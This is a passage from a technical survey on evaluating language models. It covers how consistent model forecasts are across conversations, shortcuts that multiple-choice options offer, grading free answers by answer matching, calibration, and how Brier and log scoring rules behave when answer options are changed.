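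When the questions were asked in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the groups. In a single dialogue, the violation rate fell sharply for all three models. Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the groups, and Gemma in one of the 30.

These are some of Gemini's answers from separate conversations:

| Question | Related question | Answers |
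|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | Will China not do so? | 35%, 88% |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | At least 75%? | 60%, 80% |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3%, 10% |

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but lack a set of beliefs that persists from one conversation to the next. The single dialogue is strong evidence for the claim about the rules but weaker evidence about beliefs, because a consistent second answer requires only arithmetic. If Gemini has just given a 35% probability of a blockade, it can subtract that from 100% and answer 65% for no blockade, even if the 35% was close to arbitrary.

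Reversing the order of the questions would test this. Suppose Gemini started with the negative question, gave 88% as before, and then answered 12% for a blockade. Both dialogues would be coherent, but the probability of a blockade would be 35% in the original order and 12% in the reverse order. Coherence within a dialogue therefore doesn't guarantee a stable forecast, because the first answer may simply determine the rest.

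Random variation also inflates the rates for separate conversations. The models drew their answers at random, and Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, however small. If a model answers 30% half the time and 35% the other half, asking it the same question twice will produce different answers in half of all cases. Groups with six thresholds have even more chances of a violation, because one can occur at any of the five steps between neighbouring thresholds. If each step has a 10% chance of going the wrong way, and the errors are independent, 41% of the groups will contain a violation. Asking the identical question several times would show how much of the rate is noise. Still, Gemini's answers about Taiwan add up to 123%, which is unlikely to result from small random fluctuations.

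A few question groups don't quite follow the rule they are supposed to test. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he will still hold the position on January 1, 2027. If he resigns, both answers are no, so coherent probabilities can add up to less than 1. Another pair treats a court "blocking" postal voting restrictions as equivalent to "striking down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down may be reasonable. Gemini's 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down are harder to defend, because striking down is the stricter event.

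With only 30 groups per model, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 2% to 27% for Gemini's 10% and 0.1% to 17% for Gemma's one in 30, so the study doesn't show that Gemma is more coherent than Gemini. Comparisons between rules are even less certain because each rule had only ten groups per model. The drops for Gemini and Gemma, to 10% or less, are too large to dismiss as effects of the small sample, and Qwen's rate also dropped markedly.

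Kotawala also tested a variant in which a planning model could question the other models and then submit a final set of probabilities itself. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, the probabilities in all 200 final sets added up to 1, although this took nearly seven times as many questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 3% to 5% of the sets were still inconsistent.

Several models that revise their answers at the same time can't coordinate them as easily as a single model that sees all the answers before submitting them. Kotawala also showed each model the others' original answers, but not their revisions, and asked it to estimate its own outcome again. On 20 forecasts, the average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, still far from zero.

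### Rebuilding an answer from its parts

Separate conversations don't always lead to large contradictions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on questions whose prompts contained the evidence needed to answer them. In one example, several fictional news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives their track records. In separate conversations, a model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure under each assumption about the Gazette. By the law of total probability, the correct answers fit together:

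P(closure) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Here, the probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258, and the probability of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless.

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own rebuilt answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37 nats, or about nine points for a probability near 50%. All the models were almost perfectly consistent on the simplest questions that stated every number. The gaps grew when the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually" and were largest when the event also required several linked statements to be true.

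These results suggest that coherence across conversations depends on whether the prompt determines the answer. If a model can calculate the right number every time, its separate answers will agree without any shared memory. For a forecast about Taiwan, it has to estimate from general knowledge, and its estimate may differ each time. However, Potash also used newer models and measured the size of the gaps, so the results can't be compared directly with the violation rates of Filbry and colleagues. Under the rule that any deviation counts as a violation, even an average gap of 1.5 points would produce many violations.

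Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 nats. GLM's gap mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it. Gemini's gaps more often kept the same direction, which averaging would not remove. The estimated lasting inconsistency was 0.11 nats for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, but with only 83 cases, the intervals are wide and overlap.

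Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give higher direct answers than their answers about the parts implied, while Gemini tended to give lower ones. The pattern that Tversky and Koehler found in people therefore doesn't hold consistently across these models, at least for questions of this kind. When a different wording of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

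A gap between the direct and rebuilt answers can be a sign of error. Where the gap was more than 0.5 nats, the direct answer's average error was roughly two to five times as large as where it was 0.1 nats or less. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since two very different estimates can't both be close to the truth. The two most coherent models also had only six gaps above 0.5 nats in total.

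The gap doesn't show which answer to trust, as with Joy's two classifiers. The rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' study of population estimates, rebuilt answers were often better. Whether to divide a question therefore has to be tested for each model and task.

### Repairing the probabilities

If the logical relation between the questions is known, a program can correct inconsistent answers without asking the model again. Projection replaces them with the nearest coherent set, where "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. For two outcomes with probabilities p and q, exactly one of which will happen, the new value of p is

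(1 + p − q) / 2,

and q gets the rest. If a model gives both parties a 60% chance of winning an election, each ends up with 50%. Gemini's 35% and 88% for the Taiwan questions become 23.5% and 76.5%.

With more outcomes, projection subtracts the same amount from each, unless that would make one negative. In the startup forecast, the probabilities for the four sectors add up to 2.50, which is 1.50 too high, so each sector loses 0.375. The sector that had 0.39 is left with 0.015. Dividing each probability by 2.50 would also make the total 1, but would give that sector 0.156, about ten times as much. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 doesn't determine which correction is better.

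Projection always lowers the Brier score of incoherent answers. In the election example, the original answers score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever party wins, and the corrected ones score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. If p and q are coordinates on a graph, all coherent pairs lie on the line p + q = 1, as do the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Brier score is the squared distance from the answers to the actual outcome. Projection moves an incoherent pair straight to the line, which brings it closer to every point on the line, including that outcome. The score falls by the squared distance moved, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

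The corrected forecast may still be poor, for example if it gives even odds when one party is far ahead. Subtracting the same amount from every probability also leaves the same outcome most likely, so projection can't change which option a model selects from a list.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed relation is true. Suppose a model gives two candidates 45% each because a third might win. A program that assumes there are only two candidates will raise both to 50%. If the third candidate wins, the combined Brier score for the two forecasts worsens from 0.405 to 0.50. The same program would wrongly adjust sensible answers to the questions about Elon Musk.

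Kotawala found that projection produced small but statistically clear improvements on real outcomes for three kinds of relation. It lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0137 for an event and its opposite, 0.0076 for "A and B", and 0.0048 for lists with one winner. For "A or B", the score worsened by 0.0027, which could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes the worsening to questions whose recorded outcomes didn't obey the assumed relation.

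The log score has no such guarantee. If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, projection changes them to 0.73, 0.23 and 0.03, while dividing the original probabilities by their total gives 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. Projection scores better than division if the most likely outcome happens, and much worse if the least likely one does.

Kotawala simulated a bettor who divides a stake in proportion to the stated probabilities. On questions with a single winner, projection raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.168, equivalent to about 18% more money per bet. Dividing the stake in proportion already makes the shares add up to 1, so this gain comes from subtracting instead of rescaling. With two other betting rules that make the prices coherent on their own, the gain was 0.006, or 0.6% per bet, and the 95% interval included zero.

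## Removing the options altogether

The yes/no questions in the last section still named an outcome for the model to judge. A tester can leave that out too and ask what Earth's core is mostly made of.

The four options in the original question give a model a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and they also help it in other ways. They show what kind of answer the tester wants, which is a single material rather than "metal" or a list of elements with percentages. The model can work backwards from them by checking each material against facts about density or magnetism. The options can also differ in ways unrelated to Earth's core, such as length or style, and a model may use those differences to choose an answer.

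*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of the ten options are numbers followed by "J/K" and the correct answer is a plain 0, so a model could get it right just by picking the option that looks different. Gemma 3 27B worked through the physics but left out the gas's surroundings, got 2.88 J/K and picked the closest option above that value.

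### Guessing without the question

To measure how much the options reveal, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They then tested it on held-out questions.

| Test | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
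| MMMU-Pro (images also hidden) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, but they reveal more about which one is correct, perhaps because the distractors that GPT-4 Turbo added have a recognisable style. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up selection from HellaSwag, was supposed to have fewer such problems, yet the trained model did even better on it.

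Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The table therefore shows how well a model can do from the options after being trained on a test's patterns, which is better than an untrained model of that size would do.

Larger models do well on the options alone, without special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the options without the question, along with some worked examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, and Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag. Memorised answer keys probably don't explain these results, because the models scored hardly any better than that baseline when they saw the question with the options left blank.

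Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with newer models, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. They also read what some of the models wrote while choosing, and found that some tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, these guesses matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the model chose the correct answer and in 9% of those where it didn't.

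Other choices were as shallow as critics fear. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, but the model saw only the options: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It picked the engine because that was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for checking tests, uses this distinction. It flags a question as having a shortcut if models find the correct answer from the options alone but guess a different question from the real one. It doesn't flag a question that models infer correctly. Inferring the question does use knowledge of the subject, but the test still doesn't establish that a model can read and apply the question it was supposed to answer.

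### Filtering out the giveaways

A test designer could drop the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tried this with the Ukrainian judges' exam, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and dropping the question if Haiku chose the correct answer at least five times. This left 8,128 of the 11,990 questions. From the options alone, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining questions, below the chance level of 25%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%.

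The exam's wrong options often contain a legal error. For example, one says that children under 14 may carry out "various" everyday transactions, when the correct word is "minor". A model that knows the law well enough can pick out the true statement from the options alone, so a filter built with a weaker model won't catch every such question. The same test found no leak in LEXam, another set of law questions, whose options have the form "i and iii" and mean nothing without the statements in the question.

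A model that can find the correct answer from the options alone may not answer that way when it also has the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 common-sense questions to detect reliance on the options alone, and found no sign of it in 12 models. An options-only score can therefore indicate a problem with the test, but it can't simply be subtracted from a model's ordinary score.

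### Reasoning before and after seeing the list

The options can also help a model that reads the question properly. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were given the options before reasoning than when they gave free-form answers.

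Lucky guesses explain part of such a gap. The researchers subtract them with the formula

E = (accuracy with options − 1/N) − free accuracy × (1 − 1/N).

If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them, the know-or-guess calculation predicts 70% with options, and E is the remaining 0.20. Raman and colleagues call this difference exploitation, although recognising an answer also takes some knowledge. Their program graded free answers by fixed rules, which could widen the gap by rejecting correct answers that were worded differently.

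Research has found that performance on multiple-choice questions remained a good predictor of performance on free-answer questions if the model reasoned first, saw the options only afterwards, and then had to reply with a single letter. This is hard to arrange with reasoning models because most of them reason again once they see the options.

For software agents that search through a video, the answer options seem to matter mainly at the end. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) let three agents search without the options, then showed them the options at the final step. On all six benchmarks, accuracy was within 3.4 points of the same agent's accuracy when it had the options from the start. The agents could still reason about the options at the final step, so this doesn't conflict with Raman and colleagues' result.

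One agent's results on EgoSchema, a set of questions about everyday activities, illustrate how much the format can matter:

| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options from the start | 81.0% |
| Options at the last step | 80.8% |
| Free answer, matched to the nearest option afterwards | 72.8% |
| Free answer, graded by GPT-5.4 mini | 24.2% |
| Free answer, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.2% |

Most of the free answers were evidently close enough to the correct answer to pick it out from four distractors, but not complete enough to count as correct on their own. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would suggest that the agent understood far less of the videos than it apparently did.

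*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models scored substantially higher on HiToM, a test of reasoning about what characters believe, when the options were removed. With the options present, the models tended to look for reasons to support one of them instead of working through the story. Qwen3 8B without reasoning instead fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

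### Answer matching

Free answers need a grader, and the proposal of Chandak and colleagues is to use a language model for a narrow task. Their method, answer matching, has three steps:

1. The model being tested reads the question without options and writes an answer, after reasoning if it likes.
2. Another model, the matcher, reads the question, this answer and a reference answer, which is the text of the original key.
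3. The matcher decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. Accuracy is the share that match.

If the reference answer is "iron", then "mostly iron, with some nickel" should match and "magma" should not. Human graders following the study's instructions would mark "metal" wrong because it is less specific than the reference.

The matcher can grade an answer about what Earth's core is made of by comparing it with the reference answer. Without a reference, grading is nearly as hard as answering the question, because the model has to rely on its own knowledge.

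To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two graders each accept 70% of the answers and agree on 90% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so π is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.76. The next table shows the agreement with a rule-based checker on hard maths problems answered by Qwen2.5 7B.

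| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Grading by DeepSeek V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| True-or-false judgement of each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Lucky guesses alone can't explain the low π for multiple choice. Without options, the model got about 52% of questions right. If it had known those answers and guessed the rest from four options, it would have scored 64% on multiple choice, and its results in the two formats would have matched on 88% of questions, for a π of about 0.75. The actual π was 0.26, so the options changed which questions the model got right far more than guessing would. Where the results differed, the model was right with the options and wrong without them 85% of the time.

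MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, so two people graded about 800 free-form answers to each by hand. The larger recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and even Qwen3 4B came close. Models grading without a reference agreed less, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least.

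The human graders also relied on the reference answers. Their agreement with the matchers is good evidence that a model can judge answers against a reference as a person would, but it doesn't confirm that the references are right. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers.

Matching free answers added little to the cost of a test because the 17 models compared wrote shorter replies without options, which roughly offset the cost of the matcher. With options, they often solved the problem first and then went through the list when their result wasn't on it.

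### Do the rankings change?

Removing the options changed the order of the models in the comparison of 17, which would not have happened if multiple choice inflated every score equally. R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro with free answers, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored about 60%.

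Removing the options can change how models rank, because some benefit more from the options than others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six chatbots' answers to questions about one day's news, with five options and with none. Without the options, accuracy fell by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. A model that lost 22 points would fall behind one that lost 11, even if it had led by 10 with the options.

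Model rankings can change even when models still choose from a list of options. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of several questions, the rank correlation with ordinary multiple choice was 0.87 to 0.97 on four text benchmarks but only 0.65 to 0.82 on three benchmarks with images or video. They offer the method, which still allows exact grading, as an alternative to free answers.

### Questions that make no sense alone

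Some questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", have no answer without a list of options. The same is true of unfinished sentences such as "While training the rats, the trainers have to be". Raman and colleagues used simple text filters to remove unfinished sentences and questions that referred to the options, which cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130.

Other questions are complete sentences but have too many good answers. "What is a likely effect of a drought?" could have "crop failure" as its reference answer, and a model that answers "wildfires" would be right without matching it. The tester can supply several reference answers, rewrite the question or drop it. Questions that ask which of several treatments is best, or which item is the odd one out, can't be answered without the list of options.

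Chandak and colleagues kept a question only if both human graders thought it was specific enough and had one correct answer. This left 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. For MMLU-Pro, a language model first removed more than half of the questions, and the graders then kept 493 of a sample of 800. Law, psychology and history lost the most. A free-answer version of MMLU-Pro therefore tests a different mix of subjects from the original, and comparing its score with the published multiple-choice score would mix the effects of format and question selection.

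### Confidence with and without options

Adding options can make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) asked six models 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, first without options, then with the correct answer and three distractors as options. GPT-4o mini wrote the distractors and graded the answers. The fourth column below shows the accuracy that the know-or-guess calculation predicts from the answers given without options.

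| Model | Free | With options | Predicted with options | ECE, free | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 51.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 40.3% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 31.3% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 29.2% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 29.1% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 28.6% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

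Adding answer options raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 819% in relative terms and GPT-4o's by only 109%, but the gains in percentage points were almost the same, 39 and 38. Llama's relative gain is so large because its accuracy started at 4.8%. Blind guessing on the questions it didn't know would have raised that to 28.6%, a relative gain of about 500%. Chhikara suggests that smaller models depend more on elimination, but the relative gains don't establish this. Beyond the gain expected from guessing, GPT-4o gained 22 points and Llama 15.

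When options were added, GPT-4o lost a smaller share of its correct answers than Llama 3 8B did. GPT-4o had answered about 1,520 questions correctly without options and got 137 of them (9%) wrong with options, compared with 62 of about 207 (30%) for Llama 3 8B. Chhikara also concludes that larger models are more easily distracted, because 8.0% of GPT-4o's changes between right and wrong were for the worse, compared with 4.4% of Llama 3 8B's, but this comparison doesn't account for GPT-4o having many more correct answers to lose.

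GPT-4o's calibration seems to have been better with options because its accuracy doubled while its average confidence stayed roughly the same. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, so average confidence must have been between about 70% and 77% with options and at most 80% without them. Without options it was probably close to 80%, since the model was overconfident on most free answers.

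Assigning 75% confidence to every GPT-4o answer, right or wrong, would give nearly the same ECE: 0.40 on its free answers and 0.02 on its answers with options. If GPT-4o could judge its own accuracy well, it would have been much less confident without the options. A better test of this ability is whether, within each format, the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

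Free answers also introduce grading errors. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a program that required an exact match with the reference rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The measured accuracy would be 48%, when the true accuracy was 82%. A model with an average confidence of 80% would then look badly overconfident, even though its confidence was close to its true accuracy.

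### The case for keeping the list

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because a grader can compare two letters without understanding the question. But the program that finds the letter in a reply can fail. Piercy and colleagues ran one benchmark's official scorer on answers given without the video and measured 17.3% accuracy. A more tolerant program marked 50.8% of the same answers correct, because 562 of the 868 replies put the letter in parentheses. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, had to accept letters, full answers and combinations of the two, since even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph. These faults are easy to find and fix once someone reads the replies.

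A grader model's errors are harder to notice. For the same free answers about videos, the choice of grader changed accuracy by up to 11.9 points, while repeated runs of one grader typically varied by a few hundredths of a point, so consistent results from one grader don't show that its marks are correct. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026), models marked a long computer vision exam out of 35. The best setup was off by 1.64 points on average, less than the 2.61 points by which two human graders differed. But a short instruction to be a strict grader raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 points. Marking a long exam is much harder than matching a short answer, so this result is a reason to check a matcher's prompt, but not to distrust all matching.

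New benchmarks differ in whether they keep answer options. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) keeps four options per question to avoid the problems of processing free answers. It uses cloze scoring, which agreed least with free answers in the maths comparison, though trivia questions need less working out. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a test of detective-style reasoning, uses open answers with automatic grading to allow partial credit. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) and *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial exams, use both formats. Regrading *JFinBench* with a second model gave closely matching scores.

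The best reason to keep a list of options is that the model will also be given one in actual use. For example, a program that sends customers' messages to one of ten departments needs the name of one of those ten, so it can't use a vague free-form answer. But Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice. For the rest, a score obtained with a list overstates how well most models can answer without one.

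## How scoring rules respond when options are added, split or merged

A model's score can change when a tester changes only the list of options and the model's beliefs stay the same. In the question about Earth's core, merging "basalt" and "quartz" raised the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.245 but left the log score unchanged. Whether this is a flaw in the Brier score depends on what should affect a score. Statisticians, economists and philosophers were debating this long before anyone tested language models. They mostly had human forecasters in mind, but their results apply to models too, because a scoring rule uses only the probabilities and the outcome.

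### Four requirements for a score

The economist Reinhard Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proved that only the Brier score and rescaled versions of it meet four requirements. In Greenberg's summary they are roughly these:

- Forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.
- Reordering the options doesn't change the score.
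- Adding an option that cannot be right, and that gets a probability of zero, doesn't change the score.
- The expected loss from stating p when q is correct equals the expected loss from stating q when p is correct.

Here "expected loss" means how much worse the average score is than it would be with the correct probabilities. Selten calls the last requirement neutrality.

The Brier score meets the third requirement. If the tester adds "cheese" to the list and the model gives it zero probability, the score gains a term of 0² and stays at 0.235. But some papers, including *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012), divide the sum by the number of options. Adding "cheese" lowers that version from 0.059 to 0.047, so the model's score improves by a fifth just because it gave no probability to an absurd option.

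The log score meets the first three requirements but fails neutrality. If the true chance of an event is 90% and a forecaster says 50%, the expected loss, relative to forecasting the true chance, is 0.37 under the log score. If the true chance is 50% and the forecaster says 90%, it is 0.51. Under the Brier score, it is 0.32 in both cases. Machete proves a related result about errors on either side of the truth. If the true chance is 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, but the more cautious 50% has a better expected log score.

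Selten defends neutrality on grounds of fairness: if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, the wrong one's measured distance from the truth should be the same whichever it is. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, objects that this equality doesn't hold when the list of options changes. In a version of his example, one forecaster says a train has a 50% chance of being late when the true chance is 25%. Another says a bus has a 25% chance of being late when the true chance is 50%. Each forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.125 worse than if they had given the true chance, so the two errors count equally, as neutrality requires.

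Now suppose each forecaster also knows the right probability for the other vehicle, and both know that the delays are independent. The tester asks one question with four options: both late, only the train late, only the bus late, neither late. The forecasters make no further mistakes, but their expected Brier losses are now 0.063 for the first and 0.078 for the second. Their log losses stay at 0.131 and 0.144.

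This weakens the idea behind neutrality, that the Brier score measures how far each forecaster is from the truth regardless of how the question is asked. It doesn't refute neutrality as Selten states it, because he compares two forecasts on the same list of options.

### How the wrong answers share what is left

The Brier score also depends on how evenly the distractors share the probability that the key doesn't get. Here is a model that gives the key 0.7:

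| The other 0.3 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| All on one distractor | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Evenly over three | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Evenly over nine | 0.10 | 0.36 |

A model can get a better Brier score on a ten-option test than on a four-option test without giving the correct option any more probability.

McCutcheon gives an example where this looks plainly unfair. Someone tosses a possibly biased coin. If it lands heads, the experiment stops, and if tails, someone rolls a possibly biased die. The three outcomes are heads, tails followed by a six, and tails followed by another number. Amy assigns them probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, and Beatrice assigns 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although both gave heads the same probability and nobody rolled the die.

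If the die is fair, someone who knew this would initially assign 0.70 to heads, 0.05 to tails with a six and 0.25 to tails without a six, since a six has a one-in-six chance after tails. When the coin lands heads, that person scores 0.155 (0.090 + 0.05² + 0.25²). Their belief about the die is the most accurate of the three people's, yet it gives them the worst score.

This unfairness averages out over many repetitions. The Brier score is strictly proper, so if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the person who knows the die is fair will have the best average score. The score's dependence on untested beliefs adds noise to single questions but does not reward bad beliefs in the long run. That noise is a bigger problem in a test with fifty questions than in one with thousands.

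The philosopher James M. Joyce has defended a requirement that favours Beatrice. If two forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them should be more accurate than either. Beatrice's is halfway between Amy's and one with Amy's last two numbers swapped. Joyce's reason is that nobody should be indifferent to a pill that randomly nudges their probabilities, with an equal chance of moving them towards the truth and away from it. McCutcheon replies that once the coin has landed heads, moving probability between "six" and "not six" does neither. (Joyce later came to treat the requirement as optional.)

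Removing a wrong option can also worsen the Brier score. Suppose the key has a probability of 0.10 and two distractors have 0.45 each. If the tester removes one distractor and the odds between the remaining two options stay the same, the key's probability rises to 0.18 and the log loss improves from 2.30 to 1.70, but the Brier score worsens from 1.215 to 1.339. Conversely, adding the distractor back improves the Brier score even though the key's probability falls.

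Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, reports that Fallis and Lewis reject the Brier score as a measure of accuracy because it conflicts with principles of this sort, and calls their conclusion somewhat hasty. There is some case for the Brier score here, because after the removal the model puts 0.82 on a single wrong answer, which is a firmer mistake than putting 0.45 on each of two. The score may therefore suit someone who wants to penalise firm mistakes, but not someone who wants to know how much probability the right answer received.

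### A reversal between two forecasters

The same dependence can change which of two models looks better. Suppose model A assigns three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and model B assigns them 0.57, 0.215 and 0.215. The first option is correct, and the tester then merges the two incorrect options.

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, three options | 0.320 | 0.277 | B |
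| Brier score, distractors merged | 0.320 | 0.370 | A |
| Log loss, either list | 0.511 | 0.562 | A |

B scores better on the longer list because the probability it gives to wrong answers is spread across them, and merging options removes that advantage. If the Brier score were computed from the selected answer alone, A would score better on both lists, with 0.160 to B's 0.185, but that version ignores the probability given to the correct answer when the selected answer is wrong.

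With two options, the Brier score and the log score always rank forecasters alike on a single question, because a higher probability on the correct option improves both. With more options, they can disagree. In Bickel's (2007) simulations of 200 forecasters, reported in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.983 with four options, 0.968 with six and 0.956 with eight. Merging all the distractors into one leaves the log score unchanged and makes the Brier ranking match it, so these correlations also show how far such a merger would reorder the forecasters by Brier score.

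Bickel also used five years of midterm exams from a Stanford course in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four options per question. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on individual questions and was 0.991 for the total over all 15 questions. In an older experiment by Staël von Holstein, 72 people forecast share prices in five categories, and the scores agreed less, with correlations of 0.768 to 0.938 across ten sessions. Reversals are therefore probably rare between models that are far apart in performance, but they could occur when models are close.

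### Why only the log score ignores the split

A score is called local if it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that happened. With three or more options, the log score and its multiples are the only strictly proper local scores. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for smooth functions, and McCutcheon showed that smoothness isn't needed.

The core of the proof is short. Let f(x) be the score for giving the key a probability of x, and let a forecaster believe that the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Reporting these honestly has an expected score of p₁f(p₁) + p₂f(p₂) + … If the forecaster moves a tiny amount ε from option 2 to option 1, the expected score changes by about

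ε × (p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂)).

Honesty is optimal only if this is zero for all p₁ and p₂, whichever way the probability moves. So x f′(x) must equal a constant c for every x, which gives f′(x) = c/x and f(x) = c ln x plus a constant. The argument fails with two options, because p₂ is always 1 − p₁. Every score is then local, since the key's probability determines the other one.

Locality also gives the log score a direct meaning as evidence. A tester who starts undecided between two forecasters can find the odds in favour of one by multiplying the ratios of the probabilities they gave to each key. For A and B above, the ratio is 0.60/0.57, or about 1.05. Over 100 independent questions like this one, the odds in favour of A would reach about 170 to 1. The logarithm of those odds is the difference between A's and B's total log scores. Bickel points out that no other scoring rule agrees with this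 way of weighing evidence.

### A coarse question followed by a fine one

Taking logarithms of the rule that links a narrow label's probability to its category's gives the chain rule for log scores:

ln P(label) = ln P(category) + ln P(label given the category).

If a model's probabilities are coherent, its log score for choosing directly from the full list is therefore the same as its total log score for choosing a category and then a label within it. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, call this aggregation coherence. In their example, predicting a continent and then a country within it should earn the same score as predicting the country directly.

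In one numerical example, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one happens. The coarse question asks whether the outcome is the first or one of the other two, and each answer has a probability of 0.5. The fine question asks which of the other two it is if it is not the first, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

- Log score, directly: ln 0.3 = −1.20. In two steps: ln 0.5 + ln 0.6 = −0.69 − 0.51 = −1.20.
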